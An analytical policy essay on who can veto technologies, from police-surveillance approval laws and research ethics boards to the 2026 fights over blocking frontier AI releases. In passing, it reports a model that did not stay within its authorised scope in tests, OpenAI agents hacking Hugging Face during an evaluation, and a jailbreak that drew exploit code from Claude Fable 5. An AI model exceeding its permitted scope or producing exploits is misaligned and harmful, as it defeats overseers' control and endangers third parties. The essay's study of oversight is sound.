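Oakland and San Diego both had approval laws, but Oakland renewed its contract and San Diego ended one, so having such a law didn't decide the outcome. The law did give San Diego a vote every year. The city had a five-year agreement with Flock, and without the annual review, opponents might have had to wait for it to run out or persuade councillors to reopen it. The review was due in December, but the council president brought it forward by a few weeks after the news about the internal investigation.

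Measuring the laws' effect would require comparing cancellation rates in cities with and without them. For example, if two of 20 Flock cities with approval laws cancelled, and 40 of 2,000 without such laws did, the rates would be 10% and 2%. The law still might not be the cause of the difference, because a city that passes one probably already has organised opponents of surveillance. In San Diego, the coalition that campaigned for the law also led the campaign against the licence plate readers.

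### Is the vote a formality?

Seattle has recorded 30 approvals and no refusals. The council may be approving whatever police ask for, but the agenda-setter model predicts the same record under a powerful veto, because police who know what the council will accept won't ask for more.

Suppose two police departments each want ten tools. The first applies for all ten, and its council approves them without much thought. The second expects its council to refuse four, so it applies only for the other six and proposes to keep data for less time. Both councils approve 100% of requests, but the second council has prevented four deployments and restricted six.

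Some evidence supports the second reading. Marlow, a lawyer at the ACLU, says police have rejected technologies internally because they knew a public review would go badly. That is plausible, but the ACLU promotes these laws, and his remark doesn't show how often this happens. Oakland's withdrawn camera grant is a stronger example. A member of the public there also credited oversight with cutting police use of cell-site simulators, which imitate phone masts to track phones, from dozens of times in 2007 to three times since the ordinance. Police may have had other reasons to use them less.

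Amendments are also ambiguous. Joe DeVries, an Oakland official, told Cities Today that the police will always push for more and the commission for less, and that the city tries to "strike a balance in the middle". Police who expect this might ask to store data for a year when they need only six months. If the commission then halved the period, they would still have all the time they need.

For tools already in use, the evidence favours the first reading. Berkeley's police commission approved all four technologies that came before it, and Southerland found little sign of rigorous review. Seattle's council approved new cameras against its working group's advice, so anticipation can't fully explain the approval there. Councils do sometimes use their veto, as San Diego's did, but it renewed dozens of other police tools the same night.

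Researchers could tell which of the two readings is right if they knew what police wanted before they applied. Suppliers' quotes, grant applications and early drafts of policies would show which tools a department considered and which limits it added before the first public meeting. Emails might show whether it dropped a tool because of the council or because of the price. Researchers could then compare how purchases changed after each law took effect with how they changed over the same years in similar cities without such a law. If the vote is a formality, cities with and without the law should buy much the same tools on much the same terms.

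The comparison would have to include purchases that never reached the council, such as Flock Nova. Otherwise a department that had switched from cameras to exempt software would appear to have cut back.

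## Do research ethics boards, nuclear safeguards and Indigenous consent support the case?

Research ethics boards are the best precedent for a veto over AI, because an American university may not approve a study on people that its board has rejected. But the university picks the board, and under federal rules the board should not weigh a study's long-range effects on society. The other precedents are weaker or less settled. Nuclear inspectors can't stop a country's programme, governments decide whether to grant export licences, and governments dispute whether Indigenous peoples' right to consent includes a right to refuse.

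| | Who holds the power | What it blocks | What enforces it | What it has achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ethics boards | A board, mostly insiders | Studies on people | Federal rules and funding | Many changes to studies, unmeasured effect on harm |
| Stanford's review | A faculty panel advises the funder | Grant money, until the review ends | The funder | Changes to projects, no refusals in its first year |
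| Nuclear safeguards | Inspectors and member states | Nothing directly | The UN Security Council, if it agrees | Fewer nuclear states than some predicted |
| Export licences | A government | Transfers abroad | Fines and prison | Some delay to rivals' technology |
| Indigenous consent | The people concerned | Depends on national law | National courts and ministries | Some projects stopped |

### How an ethics board stops a study

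American ethics boards, known as institutional review boards, grew out of the Tuskegee study. Sahoo and colleagues cite the boards as a model for AI. They write that the US Public Health Service observed syphilis in African American men from 1932 to 1972 without telling them their diagnosis, and left them untreated even after penicillin became available. After the scandal, the federal government required institutions that take its research money to set up boards to review studies on people before the studies begin.

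Under current US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, a research ethics board can approve a study, require changes or reject it. The institution's officials may reject a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it hasn't. The eCFR's *§ 56.112 Review by institution* contains the same rule for research regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

Suppose a hospital wants to test AI software that decides which emergency patients see a doctor first. If the research ethics board refuses, the hospital's president can't overrule it, even if a donor has already paid for the trial. The president can still cancel a trial that the board has approved.

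At a full meeting of an ethics board, approval needs a majority of the members present, so a tie stops the study. By contrast, the university committee that Sahoo and colleagues propose for military AI needs five of its eight members to vote for a veto, and a 4–4 tie lets the deal through. Under the ethics boards' rule, four votes would block the deal, so the two community representatives would need two allies instead of three.

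The rules also require researchers to report proposed changes and wait for the board to approve them, unless a change is necessary to remove an immediate hazard. An update like the one at France Télévisions, which replaced a chatbot's old software with a large language model, would have needed a board's approval under these rules. A board can also suspend or end its approval if a study causes unexpected serious harm.

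The rules favour approval in one respect. A single experienced member can approve a low-risk study without a meeting but can't refuse it. The board can refuse a study only at a full meeting, and it must then give written reasons and let the researcher respond.

Institutions have a strong financial reason to comply with ethics review. Before starting most human research with federal health funding, an institution needs a federally approved assurance and must certify that a board has approved the study. Sahoo and colleagues say that an institution without a functioning board loses its eligibility for federal research funds. A university that receives $300 million a year in federal research money would be foolish to risk it for one $500,000 study.

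Federal agencies rarely inspect the boards. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the US Congress's audit office, counted about 2,300 boards. The Office for Human Research Protections aimed to do three or four routine inspections a year. At four a year, visiting every board once would take 575 years. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021.

### Who sits on the board, and what it may consider

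A board must have at least five members, including one with no other connection to the institution. That person doesn't have to be a patient or anyone else likely to take part in a study, and four insiders can outvote them. The FDA's membership rule refers to the institution considering candidates, which implies that the institution chooses the members. Sahoo and colleagues say that federal rules protect boards from retaliation, but the sections on membership and powers contain no such protection.

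Some boards are independent of the institutions that do the research. According to GAO, their share of reviews of investigational drug research rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, while mergers, some linked to private equity investment, reduced the number of these boards. Independence from a hospital may help a board reject a project the hospital favours, but a company that sells reviews has a reason to avoid a reputation for rejecting projects.

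Under the rules, even a brave board should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". In the emergency-room trial, the board would ask whether the software might make a patient in the study wait too long, but not what would happen if every hospital bought the software and employed fewer nurses. Many AI projects never reach a board, because they use existing data and don't count as research on people.

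Some federal research on public benefit programmes is also exempt, including research on the procedures for obtaining benefits. If a federal agency ran a trial of the benefits office's fraud software, it might only have to list the trial publicly before starting, which would leave claimants with less protection than volunteers in a small drug study.

Researchers generally need informed consent from the people in a study, which gives each person a veto over their own participation. A patient who dislikes the emergency-room software can stay out of the trial, but she can't stop it for anyone else. Once the hospital adopts the software for everyone, the research rules no longer give her that choice.

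### Few refusals, many changes

The evidence on refusals is patchy and some of it is old. In *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees*, 25 committees reported on 1,143 proposals from 1994. They rejected 16, or 1.4%, and researchers withdrew another 48 before approval. Of the proposals the study analysed further, the committees approved only 31% without changes. They therefore influenced many more proposals than they rejected, though some of the changes may have been trivial.

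*Latent variable modeling and its implications for institutional review board review* reports a very different rate. Over five years, one board left 56 of 215 proposals (26%) unapproved. It may not have refused them all. They went through more revisions than the others, so some researchers may have given up. Fifty of the 56 were also in expedited review, where US rules wouldn't have allowed a refusal.

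Boards can take very different amounts of time to reach the same answer. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* describes two study proposals that went to a total of 34 boards. None objected, but their decisions took from less than a day to 130 days, with a median of 38.5 days.

Review boards also disagree about what a study needs. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) followed one hospital improvement study through 14 boards. Twelve used expedited review and two held full meetings. Eleven of the 14 sites required documented consent. Approval took 14 days on average, but the local researchers had needed 45 days to submit their applications. Patel and colleagues suggest that unclear definitions and different readings of the rules may explain that delay. If so, counting only the days a board spends on a case understates how much time review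 takes.

The US now requires most research conducted at several American institutions to rely on a single ethics board. For a study at 14 institutions, this prevents 14 different decisions but leaves 13 institutions relying on someone else's. If 50 cities each had their own veto panel, AI suppliers would probably want a single panel too, but claimants in the 49 cities that had to rely on another city's panel might not.

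It's hard to say how much harm the boards prevent. Studies as cruel as Tuskegee have become rare since boards began, as Sahoo and colleagues argue, but consent rules and public attitudes changed too. GAO found that neither federal agency had assessed how well board review protects people, partly because nobody has a validated way to measure it. By June 2024 the agencies had consulted experts about possible approaches, but GAO listed its recommendation on this as partially addressed.

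### Stanford ties grants to a review of social harm

Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to cover the risks that ethics boards leave out. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the first year, when the review covered grants from the university's AI institute:

1. Researchers submit a statement with their grant application. It names the main risks to society and says how the project's design will reduce them.
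2. The institute picks the proposals it wants to fund and sends them to the review.
3. At least two academics from different fields read each proposal and rate their concern from 1 to 5.
4. The panel either supports the project or asks the researchers to respond, sometimes more than once.
5. The panel makes a recommendation, and the institute decides whether to release the money.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent 16 back for a response, including all six of the large ones, and eventually supported every project. In a survey answered by researchers from 23 of the 35 smaller projects, 58% said the review had influenced their design, and all the respondents were willing to go through it again. These researchers may have been unusually sympathetic, since a few said they had applied to the programme because it included the review.

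One team planned to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools might use them to replace teachers, and the researchers committed to designing the system for classrooms with a teacher present. This was a real change, and it came early enough to be easy to make. But the commitment binds the researchers, not a company that later builds on their work. The panel also had no seat for schoolteachers, and Bernstein and colleagues call the absence of community members an obvious limitation.

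The panel could also be lenient. A team working on remote sensing of the Earth's surface acknowledged that authoritarian states might use its models for surveillance. The panel objected that naming the danger did nothing to prevent it, but approved the project without requiring a reply.

By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), a submission by researchers from the review and the AI institute. They found a risk of deliberate misuse in 61% of the institute's projects and a risk of excluding affected communities from the work in 26%. If no feasible safeguard is enough, the panel tells the funder that the benefits don't outweigh the risks, but the funder can disagree. Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* lists the panel's recommendations among its selection criteria,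 along with the proposal's merit.

So Stanford's review is closer to suspensive consultation than to a veto. Researchers don't get the money until the review ends, but the panel can't withhold it. The same process at a conference would come too late to change much. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) recounts that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, accepted several papers conditionally in 2021 and rejected one on ethical grounds. By then the researchers had finished the work and could publish it elsewhere.

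The federal government can withhold money because of social harm. An executive order of May 2025 paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, a category of risky biological experiments that the order defines partly by their possible consequences for society. Delarosa, Sharkey and Hollo (2025), in *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research*, explain that committees at research institutions have a central role in identifying and reporting such work. The pause therefore depends on institutions' willingness to report research that they want to do.

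### Nuclear inspectors can report but not block

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons aren't diverting nuclear material to build them. It keeps track of uranium and plutonium and inspects the places that handle them. Sahoo and colleagues call this "veto power through verification", but they concede that the agency can't impose sanctions. If it finds a violation, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, all of which have nuclear weapons, can block a resolution.

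In the benefits office, the equivalent would be an inspector who could open any file and report a high error rate to the government. The director could keep using the software unless the government acted on the report.

The inspectors also depend on access and on knowing where to look. They needed help from intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to discover Iraq's covert programme in 1991. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons.

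Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, up from five when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Sahoo and colleagues compare this with predictions of 20 to 30 or more by the 1980s. The treaty and its inspections probably deserve some of the credit, but the predictions may have been too high, and some countries had less need for a bomb because an ally promised to defend them. States also make the decisions under the treaty, so it gives no say to the people who would suffer in a nuclear attack.

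### Export licences belong to governments

Export licensing gives governments a real veto. A company that wants to send a controlled technology abroad must tell the government who will receive it and how they will use it, and the government can refuse. Sahoo and colleagues put the penalties for exporting without permission at up to $300,000 per violation in civil cases and up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. They credit controls on chipmaking equipment with delaying China's advanced semiconductors.

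This shows that a state can restrict a technology to protect its own interests, which may differ from those of the people the technology affects. Suppose an American company applies to sell controlled face-recognition software to a foreign police force. Officials might approve the sale because the country is an ally, or refuse it because the country is a rival. The people whom the police would watch have no say in either case. Export licensing also would not help the claimants in the benefits office, because the software used there never leaves the country.

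### Does Indigenous consent include the right to refuse?

Indigenous consent is the only one of these precedents that starts from the affected group. Article 10 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, says that no relocation of Indigenous peoples from their land shall take place without their free, prior and informed consent. Article 32 is more ambiguous about mines, dams and other projects on their land. It says that states shall consult them in good faith "in order to obtain" their consent before approving a project.

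A government can read Article 32 as a duty only to seek consent, so that if it consults properly and the community still says no, it may go ahead. One objection is that there's little point in asking for consent if a refusal changes nothing. James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, took a position between the two in 2009. He thought the Declaration gave no general veto, but that a serious direct effect on a people's life or territory created a strong presumption against going ahead without their consent.

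I think Anaya's reading fits the text best, because Articles 10 and 32 are worded differently and so probably mean different things. But the Declaration isn't a treaty, so whether a refusal stops a project usually depends on national law.

In India, a refusal did stop a mine. The company Vedanta wanted to mine bauxite in the Niyamgiri hills in Odisha, which the Dongria Kondh people consider sacred. In 2013 India's Supreme Court sent the question of their religious and cultural rights to the village assemblies. All 12 assemblies that met opposed the mine, and the environment ministry refused permission in January 2014.

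The villagers' power came from India's Forest Rights Act and the court's order, and the ministry kept the final decision. The state government, which supported the mine, chose the 12 villages. Those villages didn't give it the result it wanted, but another government might choose ones that would. A city that wanted its fraud software approved could give the veto to the claimants' group most likely to approve it.

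Indigenous groups have extended the idea of consent to data. First Nations in Canada developed principles known as OCAP, for ownership, control, access and possession. Genetic research best illustrates the reason for collective control. If 200 members of a community of 1,000 give DNA samples, the results may reveal something about the other 800, who did not consent.

Possession matters because a community that keeps health records on its own servers can refuse to let a company train a model on them. It doesn't have to win in court first, though it can't recall copies that a ministry or hospital already has. Tribes in the US also have some legal help, because the rule that sends a study at several institutions to a single ethics board makes an exception where tribal law requires more than one review. A tribe can therefore pass a law requiring a second review, by its own board if it has one.

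### Borrowing the rules for AI deployment

A city could use much of the ethics boards' procedure in its benefits office. The fraud software would stay off until a panel approved it, and the director could reject software the panel had approved but could not overrule a rejection. Major updates would need approval too, and the panel could suspend the software after serious harm. The state could refuse to pay for any system the panel hadn't approved, which would give the director a reason to comply even if inspectors rarely visited.

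The membership and scope would have to change. Copying the federal minimum would give outsiders one seat in five, and excluding long-range effects would prevent the panel from considering what happens to claimants if the office dismisses its human staff. Indigenous consent offers a better rule on membership, because under the Declaration peoples act through their own representative institutions. Claimants rarely have such institutions. They come and go, and many don't want to be known as claimants, so somebody would have to organise an election before the panel could represent them.

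Individual consent carries over less well. If each claimant could ask for a human decision and 400 of the 2,000 people a day did so, the four reviewers would have about four minutes for each case. If everyone asked, they would be back to 50 seconds. An individual right to refuse helps only if the office employs enough people to honour it, and it doesn't help claimants who don't know the software exists.

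A wider scope would also make decisions less predictable. Patel's 14 boards disagreed about paperwork for a single low-risk study, so panels judging the effects of AI on a whole city would probably disagree much more.

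## Who can stop the release of a frontier AI model now?

The company that built a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, can stop its release, and so can the US government and the European Commission. The US government forced two models off the market in June 2026, and since August the Commission has been able to make a company withdraw a model from the EU. The users, workers and others whom a model affects have no seat or vote in these decisions.

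### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model has met the company's own safety thresholds. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the business. Its power comes from terms that Delaware's attorney general announced in October 2025, when OpenAI needed Delaware and California not to oppose its restructuring. Under the same terms, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they make decisions about safety.

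If OpenAI's managers launched a model that its Safety and Security Committee had refused, they would break a commitment to state governments, whose attorneys general could sue the company, though a user who feared the model generally could not. An advisory board has no such legal backing. The committee's weakness is that the OpenAI Foundation's board chooses its members and could replace any who refused too often.

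It is hard to tell whether the committee has ever used its power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether the committee had halted a release, citing confidentiality.

One possible case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI chose not to release it because it "didn't quite meet the bar". Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision was made by OpenAI, not a regulator, but it could have been made by OpenAI's managers or by its safety committee. Managers who shelve a model can quickly reverse that decision if a competitor launches something similar. A refusal by the committee would be much stronger evidence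 that someone can stop a launch the managers want.

OpenAI's history gives some reason to doubt that formal powers are effective. In November 2023 its non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, says the board "dissolved on contact with him".

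### Anthropic's Trust and its changing promises

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a less direct power. Its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, can choose some of its directors, and eventually a majority, but they don't vote on releases. If they thought Anthropic was about to launch a dangerous model, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the model might be released before they succeeded.

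Shareholders can also override the Trust. Anthropic has said that a large enough supermajority of them can change its powers without the trustees' consent. Critics complain that the company hasn't published the Trust agreement, so outsiders can't judge how secure the Trust is. For example, if investors who want faster releases held 80% of the votes, they could change the Trust's powers under a 75% threshold but not under a 90% one.

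Promises about when to stop are even easier to change. Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models, included a pledge to pause development if safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic then rewrote the policy, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A pause by one company achieves little if its rivals carry on, so Anthropic had a reason to drop its pledge to pause in cases where rivals are close behind. But a company also has the most to lose from pausing in those cases, so that is when outsiders would most have needed the pledge to be binding.

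Companies sometimes choose to restrict their own AI systems. Gadinis reports that in April 2026 Anthropic decided its most capable model was too dangerous for general release and limited it to a small group of cybersecurity partners. He also describes Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses, which has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019 and once refused to put real-time face recognition on police body cameras. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, accepts that Anthropic may have acted responsibly, but says that a regime that depends on who runs the company "is not a safety regime".

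### How Washington withdrew Claude Fable 5

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It called for a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test frontier models' hacking abilities before release, as the Institute for Law & AI explains. Ten days later the government stopped two models that were already on the market.

Anthropic had just launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government sent the company a letter on 12 June ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers because it saw no other way to be sure of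 complying.

The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) says that a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found it. According to Anthropic, the method was to ask Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The flaws Fable found were minor and already known, and other companies' models could find them too. But TechCentral reports that Fable also wrote code to exploit one of the flaws.

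This makes the severity hard to judge. A company's own security staff would also ask a model to find and fix flaws, so a safeguard that blocked such requests would block much of the model's defensive use. Working exploit code is more worrying, but less so if rival models already produce it.

The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Neither side described the technical changes that led to the approval.

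### Was the order lawful?

The letter became public when Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" notice, a confidential letter telling a company that it now needs a licence to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says that Commerce has used these notices fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, but never so broadly.

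One rule that Commerce cited covers military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China. The order, however, applied to almost everyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, regardless of nationality or occupation.

It is harder to say whether using Fable counts as an export at all. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who types a question and reads the reply never sees the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the Commerce Department ruled in 2016 that "potential access" to technology isn't a release.

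Commerce's best reply would probably be to point to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. A foreign laboratory could copy some of Fable's abilities this way without ever seeing its weights, and Anthropic has often complained of such copying. The essay compares this to ordinary software. People can recover source code from a finished program, though the work is slow and difficult, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program in the United States as an export. The comparison is good, but it would weaken if distillation turned out to be much easier than recovering source code.

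An order of doubtful legality kept two models offline for almost three weeks because Anthropic obeyed it at once. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so customers got the models back long before a court would normally have decided the case.

### The complaint that nobody knew the criteria

Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim's complaint that the order was "not based on any formal testing process or agreed-upon thresholds". Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company supports a government power to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

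Suppose a company could spend $20 million on stronger safeguards. If the government had published a rule against releasing any model from which testers can get working exploit code within 1,000 hours, the company could run the test and find out whether its safeguards were good enough. Without a rule, it might spend the money and still have to withdraw the model a week after launch.

The government has a legitimate reason to keep some details secret, because an exact description of a jailbreak would help attackers, but that doesn't justify hiding the threshold. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the June executive order asked agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking models, so the public may not see the next set of criteria either.

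The order also affected companies it wasn't addressed to. Later in June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to "a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so a formal refusal wasn't needed. As in the agenda-setter model, the threat of a veto was enough, but OpenAI had no published criteria for what the government would accept.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the voluntary testing programme had become a compulsory licence in practice. He wrote that the administration didn't seem to know what standards a company had to meet, so he predicted that it would refuse every general release until it had some. That was too pessimistic, since Commerce approved Fable 5 by the end of the month. But Commerce didn't publish its reasons, so the approval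 doesn't help the next company much.

### What the European Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel or change the fine.

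These powers have a clearer legal basis than the Fable order, but the Commission doesn't approve models in advance. A company can launch first, and the Commission, like a human reviewer who is "on the loop", then has to find a problem and act on it.

Independent scientists on an official panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider. A claimant who loses benefits because of software built on a frontier model belongs to neither group. She can complain to a national authority, but she has no vote on whether the model stays on sale.

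### Competing plans for approving releases

The Fable episode left many people wanting a more predictable process, and by the autumn companies and legislators had put forward several plans.

| Plan | Could it block a release? | Role for affected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Anthropic | Yes, through an agency or a court | Comments on which developers the rules cover |
| Hassabis | Only once the tests became compulsory | Board seats for open-source developers |
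| OpenAI's June framework | No, though it could delay one | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, for an "imminent catastrophic risk" | None reported |
| Warner's July bill | No, but it would fine providers that withheld access | None reported |
| White House accord | No | None reported |
| Embedded evaluators | No | None |
| California's SB 53 | No | None reported |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares frontier models to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wants an agency like the US Federal Aviation Administration to regulate them. Qualified outsiders would test each large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

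In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) offers a more cautious version. The rules would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The agency could act in four situations:

- the company hasn't published the required reports or evaluations;
- its outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
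- the evaluator lacked the time or access to do the job properly;
- the company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the agency, such as requiring it to ask a court for each remedy or barring it from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk.

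That last restraint would give the evaluator a lot of power. Suppose the agency's scientists believe a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, but the company and its evaluator disagree. The agency could act only if it could fault the evaluator or the conditions of the evaluation. A company would therefore want a lenient evaluator. Anthropic recognises this danger and suggests that the government could assign evaluators at random.

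Anthropic's plan might also have prevented the Fable order, because a jailbreak that another company finds isn't by itself one of the four situations. Legislators should consider that Anthropic wrote a rule it benefits from, though that doesn't make the rule a bad one.

Civil society groups could comment each year on which developers the rules should cover, but they couldn't vote on a release. Even with a vote, they might have little to decide, because the only grounds for objecting would be the four dangers, which don't include discrimination or job losses.

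In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis prefers a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would provide most of the money. The body would use scores on regularly updated benchmarks to decide which models counted as frontier. At first, companies would voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to enter the US market.

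Only the second stage amounts to a veto. In the first, a company that expected a bad result could decline to take part. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US telecommunications regulator, told TechCentral that with voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". The body could still be useful in the first stage by working out which tests predict real harm.

Hassabis would put independent technical experts on the board, along with representatives of open-source developers, who are stakeholders because the body could block their models. TechCentral objects that countries which use frontier AI but don't build it would have no say. A South African hospital could come to depend on a model and then lose it because of a decision in Washington. The plan also leaves the government's export powers in place, so Commerce could send another letter like the one in June.

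Hassabis wanted his proposed AI watchdog to start work before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, developed with the involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

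OpenAI's framework of June 2026 would require an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI couldn't block a model, and that a company could release one if CAISI missed a deadline. This is suspensive consultation with a time limit. Suppose the limit is 30 days, each evaluation takes CAISI's whole staff three weeks, and three companies submit models on the same day. CAISI would finish only one evaluation by the deadline, and the other two companies could release their models before their evaluations were finished.

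### Oversight without a power to refuse

The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 has no legal force. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Such a committee might stop a launch, but only if the company gave it that power and respected its decision.

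Embedded evaluators, like the Apollo Research staff who will work inside OpenAI, can't stop a release either. If they find something alarming the day before a launch, they can tell OpenAI, but OpenAI still decides whether to release the model.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. The aim is to gather evidence for later policy. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

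A law of this kind lets the state compare what a company does with what it promised. That helps if the company breaks its promise, but less if it changes the promise first, as Anthropic did in February. To deal with such changes, a state would need its own minimum standard.

### Why Congress hasn't settled it

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, comes closest to a statutory power to block a release. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Much would depend on how officials and courts interpreted that phrase. If "imminent" meant within days, the Secretary might not be able to act in time to stop a risk that takes months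 to develop.

The text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) published by Representative Trahan's office also defines deployment narrowly, as making a model available to a third party. A company that used a dangerous model only for its own research wouldn't have deployed it, although the power to suspend development might still apply. Models can cause harm without being released to customers, as when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during an internal evaluation in July 2026.

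Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a full House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan's office says the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. If the federal rules proved weak, the bill might leave the public with less protection than before.

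Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act of July would require companies to give the National Security Agency their model's weights at least 21 days before release. The minimum fine for failing to comply would be $100,000 for each day the model stays available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A company whose model earned $10 million a day could pay that minimum with 1% of the income. The text from Senator Warner's office (2026) defines frontier models by their ability to do dangerous tasks, so the bill, unlike Anthropic's plan, could cover a cheap model from a small company.

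On 16 September, Republican senator John Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his bill requiring a kill switch in every advanced AI model sold in the United States. He sought unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if one senator objects. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected that the rule might cover search engines and medical software, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

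Kennedy's bill would have let the company decide whether to use the switch. Anthropic had already shown in June that it could turn off a model on its own servers within hours, so the bill would have added little for models run that way. If anyone can download a model's weights, the company's switch wouldn't turn off the downloaded copies.

On 1 October, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican objection had also blocked an AI safety bill from Warner, who promised to keep pushing it. Wider talks between the parties had stalled by then, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November elections.

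### Who could overrule a federal regulator?

Even if a law created a strong power to block releases, the President might still have the final say. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, wants an office that could block releases, and the Treasury wants an AI body modeled on FINRA that reports to a Treasury official. In both cases, Gadinis says, the President could dismiss the official in charge.

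A President could misuse that control by pressing the regulator to refuse a model from a company he disliked, or to approve one from a company he favoured. Anthropic's idea of making the agency go to court would help against improper refusals, because a judge could reject a baseless case. It would do little about improper approvals, since the agency could choose not to bring a case.

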